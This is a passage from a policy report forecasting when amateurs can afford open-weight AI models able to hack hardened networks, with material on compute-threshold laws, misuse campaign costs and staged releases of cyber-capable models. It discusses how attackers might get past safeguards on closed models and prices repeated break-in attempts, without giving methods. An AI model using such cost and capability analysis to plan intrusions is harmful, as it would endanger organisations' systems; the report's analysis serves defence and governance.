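On the release route, the amateur still pays for each use. The estimate to use for forecasting that price is Gundlach and colleagues', which has the price of a given benchmark score falling five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a break-in that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two. Roodman and Bye estimate a faster fall, thirteenfold a year, but they also found that the fall slows the longer ago a performance level was first reached, so the slower rate is safer for forecasts beyond the first year.

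Individual price comparisons can suggest much faster rates. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and calculated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which is four months newer. At that pace, the price would fall 15-fold in a year. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months apart, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28, a pace of 9,000-fold a year. Most of that second difference comes from how the two companies set their prices, so the pace can't continue. But an amateur who switches from a closed model to a cheap open one may immediately save more than a year of progress would save them.

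Running costs now matter most for attacks that need many attempts. If a run costs $42 and one in ten succeeds, an amateur with $2,000 can expect several successes, assuming failed runs cost about the same. At $2,000 per run, the same amateur gets one try.

### A forecast for breaking into a hardened network

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy without human help. This is the capability to forecast. According to Constantin, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. So that the forecast can be scored, an open-weight model counts as having the capability once an independent tester finds that it succeeds in at least half of ten or more attempts, starting with the same access Astra had.

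OpenAI launched the model in mid-November 2026, so the clock starts there.

| Event | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes weights with this capability | March to September 2027 | measured lags of 4 to 10 months |
| An amateur can afford it on rented hardware | the same months | runs already cost about $168 |
| It runs on one gaming card | October 2027 to September 2028 | 11 to 22 months |
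| An amateur can train such a model | 2029 to 2035 | the formula, from an assumed $1 billion to $3,000 |

The release route comes first by at least two years, so this estimate uses its date. There is perhaps an even chance that amateurs will be able to afford this capability by the end of June 2027, and a four-in-five chance by the end of that year. These odds are a judgement based on the lags above, and they allow for delay. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the closed frontier of late 2026 during 2027, which is consistent with these odds.

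The first assumption is that someone will keep publishing models close to the frontier. A handful of mostly Chinese companies now do so. Moonshot has started to remove hacking material, and in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews. If those rules are extended to general models, the date when amateurs get the capability could be a year or more later. Legal duties tied to training compute could also delay a release, while a leak would bring the date forward.

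The forecast also treats Zero Energy like the tests used to measure the lags, but it may be harder to match. Both networks in Doing Life contained a planted way in, whereas in Zero Energy GPT-6.2 Astra had to find its own by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing tools. That resembles exploit writing, the task on which Kimi K3 did worst. There is some evidence to the contrary, since GLM-5.3 has turned published security fixes into working attacks on Firefox. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12 failures are also not conclusive, because a model with a true success rate of 22% would fail 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

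The starting date is also debatable. GPT-6 Astra, the older OpenAI model, was already out in October and also solved Zero Energy, at a median cost of $429. Counting from its release would make the forecast at least a month earlier. Some amateurs may not have to wait for open weights if they can get past the safeguards on the closed models.

These dates don't forecast widespread harm. Adding the 8 to 14 months that file sharing and deepfakes took to spread after the last missing ingredient arrived would put widespread harm between November 2027 and November 2028, but break-ins might become common earlier with weaker models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made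 hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited only old weaknesses, so an organisation that hasn't fixed such flaws gains little from the months before an open model can defeat a hardened network.

In July, AISI warned that its measured gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a model from June, so open developers reproduced at least part of that advance on schedule. Zero Energy represents another jump, and the same warning applies. AISI spent five months building the network, and its chief executive had expected it to withstand AI models for much longer. Testing the next open model on the network will give better evidence than extrapolating from the last one.

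## Judging how much time a compute threshold buys

Laws with compute thresholds impose duties on companies that train very large models. They don't restrict amateurs, who couldn't come near the thresholds. At the efficiency and prices of Meta's LLaMA run, $3,000 buys about 3.6×10^20 FLOP of training, and the threshold for the EU's strictest rules on general-purpose models is 27,500 times higher. Such a law can delay amateurs only by changing what large developers publish or when they publish it.

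### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | in force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | report large training runs and safety tests to the government | revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | publish safety information, report serious incidents within 15 days | in force since January 2026 |
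| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | much as in California, but report within 72 hours | from January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Its developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks to safety and fundamental rights. The Commission can put a model below this threshold in the same category if it is equally capable.

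President Biden signed the American order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Order 14409, issued in 2026, sets up voluntary government oversight of "covered frontier models" but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, contains the text of the Californian law. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a short report on it, covering matters such as its intended uses, by the day of release. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which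 is far more harm than a sexual deepfake or an ordinary fraud causes.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have gone further by barring large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops that ban and follows California closely. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

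The state laws probably delay a release by a few weeks at most. A developer can publish the required report on the day the model comes out, and California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing risk plans voluntarily. The EU's duty to reduce risks could take longer to meet, because a developer might have to retrain a model or add safeguards, but nobody has measured that delay. A reasonable guess is a delay of zero to three months for a model above the threshold and no delay for one below it.

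These laws may help more by warning governments early. California's large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, officials could learn of a dangerous ability well before the public can use it. That would lengthen the adaptation buffer without delaying the model. But the summaries are confidential, so this works only if officials warn the people who have to prepare.

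Export controls on chips are a separate tool that limits who can buy powerful hardware, whatever the buyer trains on it, though gaming cards stay on general sale. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls themselves provide no way to check who is using a chip after its sale or whether a middleman in a third country has passed it on.

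### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A fixed threshold covers a given capability for a limited time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Suppose a capability first needs *m* times the threshold, and better algorithms divide the compute it needs by *g* each year. After *t* years it needs *m*/*g*^*t* times the threshold. It drops below the threshold when that figure reaches 1, which happens after

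*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*) years.

The laws set their thresholds in operations, not dollars, so the formula leaves out chip prices. The table uses the slow, central and fast rates of algorithmic progress from the forecast of training costs.

| Compute first needed | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | under 7 months |
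| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers any given capability for longer, by the times in the middle row.

Kimi K2.5 caught up with Grok 4 faster than any of these rates would allow. Grok 4 took 50 times the EU's compute threshold to train. At sixfold progress a year, training a model of that ability should have required more compute than the threshold for another 2.2 years, and even at 60-fold, for more than 11 months. Kimi K2.5 matched it in under seven months with a little over half the threshold.

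The formula failed here mainly because xAI had used far more compute than it needed. The right value for *m* is the least compute anyone could have used to reach the capability at the time, which nobody knows when a capability first appears. Using the first developer's actual compute therefore gives something close to an upper limit on how long the threshold will last.

At LLaMA's prices, 10^25 FLOP costs about $80 million, so amateurs still can't train a model that has only just dropped below the threshold. But a company that trains one can publish the weights without the duties that apply above the threshold.

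### What the count leaves out

Training compute is also an incomplete measure of what people can do with a model, most obviously because they can fine-tune it. In the EU, somebody who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the work uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for systemic-risk models is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. Fine-tuning LLaMA into Alpaca took one four-millionth of that amount. California counts a developer's later fine-tuning of its own model toward that model's total, but its definition of a frontier developer appears to cover only people who have themselves used 10^26 operations, so an amateur who removes the refusals from a downloaded model would have no duties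 under it.

A distilled model's compute count starts from zero, leaving out the expensive training of the stronger model it learned from. The first version of New York's law covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. But its duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training such models, so a small company that made one cheap distilled model would still have been exempt. The 2026 text has no distillation clause.

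The thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a model. An attacker can let the model reason for longer or try again after each failure. At $42 a run and a one-in-ten success rate, about $920 buys 22 attempts and a 90% chance of at least one break-in. Anyone who judges a model's danger by a single attempt, or by its training compute, will miss this added risk.

Published weights are a different kind of gap, because the laws apply to them at first. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the EU exempts some open-source models from its rules, but not those with systemic risk. In California, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. The developer therefore has duties up to the day of publication, but after that no one can recall the copies, even if the developer is penalized.

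All of this assumes that regulators know how much compute a developer used. Ansari found that the EU and the United States relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them or to detect undeclared training runs.

### How many models will cross the line

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold over time, though some dangerous models stay below it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models developers would train with more than 10^26 FLOP.

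| By the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI first projected the size of each year's largest training run from spending, chip performance and the length of the run. It then assumed that other developers' runs would trail the largest one roughly as they did from 2010 to 2024. In the median scenario, the hardware for the largest run costs $200 billion by 2030, while in the conservative scenario investment levels off at $30 billion. Raising the threshold tenfold would postpone the problem by only about a year at first, and the median projection still has over 100 models above that higher threshold by 2030.

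The projection counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek V3 and R1, which share a base model, count as one. It also leaves out models that are not highly cited, widely used or otherwise notable. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and fewer than half of them were notable. Regulators who have to deal with every version of every model would therefore have more to cover than the projection includes.

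A regulator with 235 models to examine will be tempted to raise the threshold, and some researchers have recommended that the EU move to 10^26. By the formula, that would shorten coverage of any given capability by 1.3 years at the central rate of progress. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, so that the definition keeps applying to models "at the frontier". The recommended threshold will presumably rise with the frontier. A rising threshold suits a law about new and unknown abilities, but not one meant to limit amateur misuse, which depends on fixed capabilities. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law.

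### Harmful campaigns on cheap hardware

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri, a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, estimated how much computing some harmful campaigns would take with models of under 30 billion parameters. Puri based each campaign on a real case.

| Campaign | Based on | What the AI had to produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails and two images | 15 to 30 days |
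| Botnet | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Voice-clone fraud | scam calls reported in 2023 | a spoken answer each time the victim talks | 1 to 2 seconds an answer |
| Fake nudes | DeepNude | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |

Puri ran open models on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, and measured how much calculation and memory traffic each email, image or second of speech required. A simulation then combined these measurements many times, varying factors such as message length and model size. Puri widened the results tenfold in both directions to allow for steps the simulation missed and for more efficient software.

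For every campaign, a single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could supply enough compute for much of the estimated range. Ten V100s could supply more than the upper estimates, and Puri estimated that such a cluster would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Neither chip was under export control.

Puri says governments can't simply set the limits low enough to stop such campaigns, because ordinary work needs more computing than the campaigns do. The table below gives the paper's figures for five business and academic workloads, in teraFLOP (TFLOP), or trillions of operations. The last row is a separate calculation from Puri's ranges for the botnet, whose posts had 50 to 100 tokens each. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it writes.

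| Workload | TFLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a 20-seat call centre's calls for a day | 10 to 100 |
| Filtering a day's email for 1,000 staff | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation system | 1 million to 10 million |
| Writing all the botnet's posts | 10,000 to 600,000 |

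The finding is stronger than these figures support. The botnet needs more computing than the call centre or the email filter, and about as much as the car or the protein study. The email figure is also wrong. The paper gives 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 people receiving 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million. Correcting this raises the filter to about 10,000 TFLOP, the same as the smallest version of the botnet.

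Puri's practical conclusion still holds, because it requires only that harmful and legitimate uses overlap in how much compute they need. A cap low enough to stop the botnet would also stop a good deal of ordinary business and research. A gaming card running at its full speed of 10^14 FLOP per second could write all the posts in under two hours, and no government could police computing on so small a scale.

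The simulation covers only the computing. It assumes that the phishers have already broken into the company's email accounts, and it leaves out the cost of tuning a model to a particular voice. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for every campaign, but expects they soon will be if they aren't already. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed for a middling benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. The harm is less certain than the cost, because although Puri describes the Brexit botnet as thought to have influenced the referendum, nobody has shown that it changed the result. The study is good evidence that amateurs can already afford these campaigns, but provides little evidence of how many will try or succeed.

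### Whether compute works as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research group Cohere For AI, made a broad case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, since better data, fine-tuning and extra computation at run time can all make up for a smaller training run. On this view, a threshold written into law will cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. If governments use thresholds anyway, Hooker recommended adjusting the numbers over time and combining them with other measures of risk.

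One of Hooker's examples is that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Falcon model, which has 180 billion. The difference is smaller in compute, the measure used in the laws. Llama 3 has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but it took about a fifth of the compute because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Still, Llama 3 came out only seven months after Falcon.

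Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the main answer two months before Hooker's paper, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. But a developer can calculate it before training starts, at almost no cost, and outsiders can check it at least roughly. Tests of dangerous abilities are expensive and need a finished or nearly finished model. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. The safeguards a model needs would depend on the results of that scrutiny, not on its compute.

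The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both reject using a FLOP count alone to decide whether a model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler's answer works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose only some time and money on tests. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because they get no closer look. For amateur misuse, missing a dangerous model is the worse error, as Kimi K2.5 illustrates. The EU can partly address this by designating a smaller model based on its capabilities, if the Commission does so before the weights are public, whereas California's definition depends on compute alone.

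### Lowering the threshold

To keep covering the same capability, a threshold would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If they became six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two. Several proposed international agreements would start with low limits. The strictest, from Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP and any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Other proposals set the ban at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

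In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined whether inspectors could enforce such limits as the limits fall. Inspectors have to watch the chips in declared data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory, and find hidden clusters. They think the first two tasks stay manageable, partly because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips and three firms make the memory. Finding hidden clusters becomes the hardest task, because a smaller site looks like any other building.

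In the table, the last column assumes that each H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, 40% of its peak.

| H100 chips | Power | What an observer could see | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | large water-cooling plant on a small building | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | nothing unusual, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

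In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Power records are not much better, because millions of ordinary businesses draw as much electricity as 100 frontier AI chips. Sales records help more. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the other 4.5 million could include a large hidden cluster.

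These figures give a rough limit on how long a falling threshold could be enforced against a violator who has ten months to do the computation. Satellites can usually find the 10,000 chips needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time, but not the 1,000 needed to reach 10^25. The threshold would fall between these levels in 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year, 1.3 years if it is sixfold and under seven months if it is 60-fold. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner who disguises a site could hide even 10,000 chips.

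The analysis leaves out gaming cards, so it doesn't cover the hardware amateurs own. An enforced agreement could still protect against amateurs for a while by stopping companies from training the models that amateurs would later download, but it wouldn't affect weights already in circulation.

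## Planning a staged release and judging how long it holds

OpenAI made the best-documented early attempt at a staged release in 2019, with a model that could write convincing text and do little else.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

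| Stage in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of the full model | What OpenAI reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | many groups could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | 50% | more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | no strong evidence of misuse |

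In May OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed before moving to the next stage. They included how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how soon others would publish a copy, and how much demand there was for good uses. The list contained no numbers, so outsiders couldn't tell what result would have stopped the next release.

Four research groups got early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. In a Cornell study, people rated text from the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI gave the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model.

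The delay produced no reliable way to spot machine-written text. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a usable one would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If one post in a hundred is machine-written and a detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine posts, people wrote 84% of the posts it flags.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI watched websites and forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The researchers found no sign that anyone had started writing code to use the model for spam or phishing. They couldn't see what states or organised criminals were doing.

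Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling had copied the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published their weights between OpenAI's August and November stages. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that a delay works only if a model is hard to reproduce, and that the best tool for detecting generated text is a similar generator. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, describes a separate copy in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had meant to publish it too but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

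The restriction therefore held for six to nine months. OpenAI acknowledged in November that models larger than GPT-2 had come out since August, and said it had kept to its schedule so that the field would have a test case of a full staged release.

MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers called the original decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. Several developers followed OpenAI in holding back their own larger models. Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's report and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on GPT-2 in 2024 and warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also thought governments rarely give up a power once they have it, but still wanted them to monitor the effects of AI more systematically.

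The lack of misuse during those nine months doesn't show that the delay worked, since there may have been little to prevent. The full model has been public since November 2019, and the expected flood of disinformation didn't follow. OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of this model, although it had no way to measure that danger in February.

GPT-2 also shows how long a developer could hold back a model if nobody else published one. The Brown students' copy would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google donated the computing. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. By January 2026, training a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 took three hours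 and cost $73.

The cost of the training run fell from $43,000 to $73, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is slower than the 4.2-fold in the most cautious forecast for the retraining route, though Karpathy thinks 2.5 is an underestimate. At a steady 2.5-fold a year, an amateur with $3,000 could have paid for the run by about the start of 2022. So even if every other developer had kept its copy private, the restriction would have held back amateurs for about three years.

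### Restricted access in 2026

Anthropic had stronger grounds for holding back Claude Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

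On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, and to stage mock attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It would release models of this class to everyone only once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

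OpenAI put more weight on checking who its users were. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April it began expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed verification. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. GPT-5.5 refuses an ordinary user's request for code that exploits a published flaw. A verified defender gets working code to try on a test server. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a small group protecting critical infrastructure, will run the attack on a live target. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less often, and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

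Both companies then let in more people. The table sets Anthropic's stages beside the models that could replace Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | about 50 organisations have Mythos Preview | |
| about 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public, behind safeguards | 2 weeks |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 8 weeks |
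| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, behind safeguards | 9 weeks |
| July | open-weight Kimi K3 finishes AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts | about 3 months |
| 21 August | business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code | 4½ months |
| early November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 months |

The June group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of these partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that cheap, fast models with strong hacking abilities were "around the corner", and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best defensive tools.

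Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Its safeguards blocked some legitimate security work. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Anthropic's testers and outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the new safeguards without finding a general way round them. But Anthropic had not announced in advance what result would be good enough, so outsiders could not judge whether the model had passed.

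In August, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities through a scanning product, without giving customers the model itself. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. OpenAI had taken a similar step in June, when it let vetted security firms build GPT-5.5 into their own products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

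### How much time the restriction gained

For about two weeks, Anthropic was the only company known to have a model this good. That assumes GPT-5.5 counts as comparable, since it did almost as well on AISI's 32-step attack. A comparable model could be downloaded after about three months if one success in ten is enough, or after seven months if it has to be as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor on several harder networks.

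The defenders' real head start was somewhat longer, because many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. But the restriction gained three to seven months only in comparison with a release without safeguards. It gained less time compared with a public release behind the safeguards of April 2026, which would have stopped some attackers. It also gained less time against anyone who could get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5.

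A delay of months is consistent with earlier cases. No published model matched GPT-2 for six to nine months, and Stable Diffusion came out about four and a half months after DALL·E 2. But Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA lasted only one week because somebody leaked the weights.

### Moonshot's filtered release

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and online service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company had removed hacking data from both its training text and its reinforcement learning tasks. It also trained a version without these cuts for comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

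| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still kept 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because the general programming skills that Moonshot left in are also useful for hacking. On these figures, Moonshot avoided releasing the open-weight model that is best at hacking, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. But staying below the strongest open model still allows the gradual build-up of danger that OpenAI's researchers warned about with gpt-oss.

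Moonshot ran the comparison on its own test, and outsiders can't repeat it without the unfiltered version. The results don't show whether the filtering delayed any misuse, or how much it would cost to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning. To measure that cost, researchers would have to retrain the model the way an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The hosted stage, which lasted 12 days at most, was also too short to work as a safety check. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights appeared. AISI's results came out in December, weeks after the model became available to download.

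### Choices to make before the first stage

A developer should settle the whole plan before anyone outside gets access, because a delay becomes harder to accept once customers are waiting and rivals are selling. The example plan below is for a hacking ability and ends with publishing the weights, though many developers will choose to stop earlier.

| Stage | Who gets access | Condition for the next stage | Can the developer undo it? |
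|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | maintainers of the most widely used software | most of the serious flaws they found have fixes in users' hands | yes |
| 2 | vetted utilities, hospitals and security firms | products built on the model return only findings and patches | yes |
| 3 | customers of those products | outside testers can't find a general way round the safeguards | yes |
| 4 | the public, behind safeguards | a version retrained for harm adds little to what amateurs can already do | yes |
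| 5 | anyone, as downloadable weights | none | no |

#### Who goes first

The best early users are those whose repairs protect the most other people. A company that maintains a web browser can protect hundreds of millions of users with one update, while a hospital can protect only itself. But hospitals and water companies can't rely on the big suppliers alone, because they also run old or specialised systems that nobody else will check.

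Each new participant also adds an account that someone could steal or misuse. From 1 June, OpenAI therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. Governments may ask for early access. OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance in April so they could apply for access, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The same access could help their intelligence agencies attack other countries' systems.

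Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company in that position can favour its customers or leave out its competitors, even without meaning to. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early users. Researchers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it, and a board would remove that pressure. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. But a board would need to decide in days, since a three-month window leaves little time for applications.

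#### What early users must deliver

Early users should agree to report which flaws they have fixed as well as which they have found, because finding a flaw does not by itself make users safer. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic then said the bottleneck was checking, reporting and repairing them. The partners agreed to share information with each other only "to the extent they're able", so a stricter programme would set a deadline and a standard form for reports.

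For models that mainly affect people's opinions or safety, the useful result of a staged release may be research. OpenAI's partners measured how convincing GPT-2's text was and how well people could detect it, and OpenAI used both results.

#### What triggers the next stage

A trigger should be a measurement that an outsider can repeat, with the passing result fixed in advance. Otherwise the people who want to release will decide afterwards that the result was good enough. The developer and the authorities also have to agree on what counts as failure. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, apparently because it had seen someone get around the safeguards. Anthropic thought the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

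One trigger for the next stage of release should be the arrival of an open-weight substitute, but testing for one takes more runs than evaluators usually do. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at the 32-step attack. If its true success rate is 30%, and the plan is to move to the next stage once an open model also succeeds in at least three of ten attempts, an equally good open model would miss that threshold 38% of the time.

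If the trigger is six successes in 30 attempts, an equally good model would miss it only 8% of the time. A much weaker model, with a true success rate of 10%, would reach it by luck about 7% of the time. AISI paid $42 for each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and at that price 30 attempts would cost roughly $1,300.

#### What to do if a rival releases first

The first developer's response should depend on how the rival releases its model. If the rival keeps it on its own servers behind reasonable safeguards, most amateurs still can't use the dangerous ability freely. The first developer can then keep its restrictions but should give defenders access faster, since a comparable open model is probably only months away.

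If the rival publishes weights, restricting the same ability no longer keeps it from amateurs, and every defender still waiting for access is at a disadvantage. The developer should open that ability to defenders at once and restrict only what its own model still does better. It shouldn't publish its own weights in response without testing the model, which may have other dangerous abilities that the rival's lacks.

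#### Why the weights come last

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it was switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, according to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later restored access to Fable 5. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, then correct it and restore access.

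Moonshot can't do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, even if somebody discovers next year that a little fine-tuning makes it far better at hacking. The tests before this stage therefore have to cover what people might do with the model over several years, including with better software and more training. A hosted stage of a few months would at least let outsiders run these tests and the developer act on the results.

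### Signs that a restriction is failing

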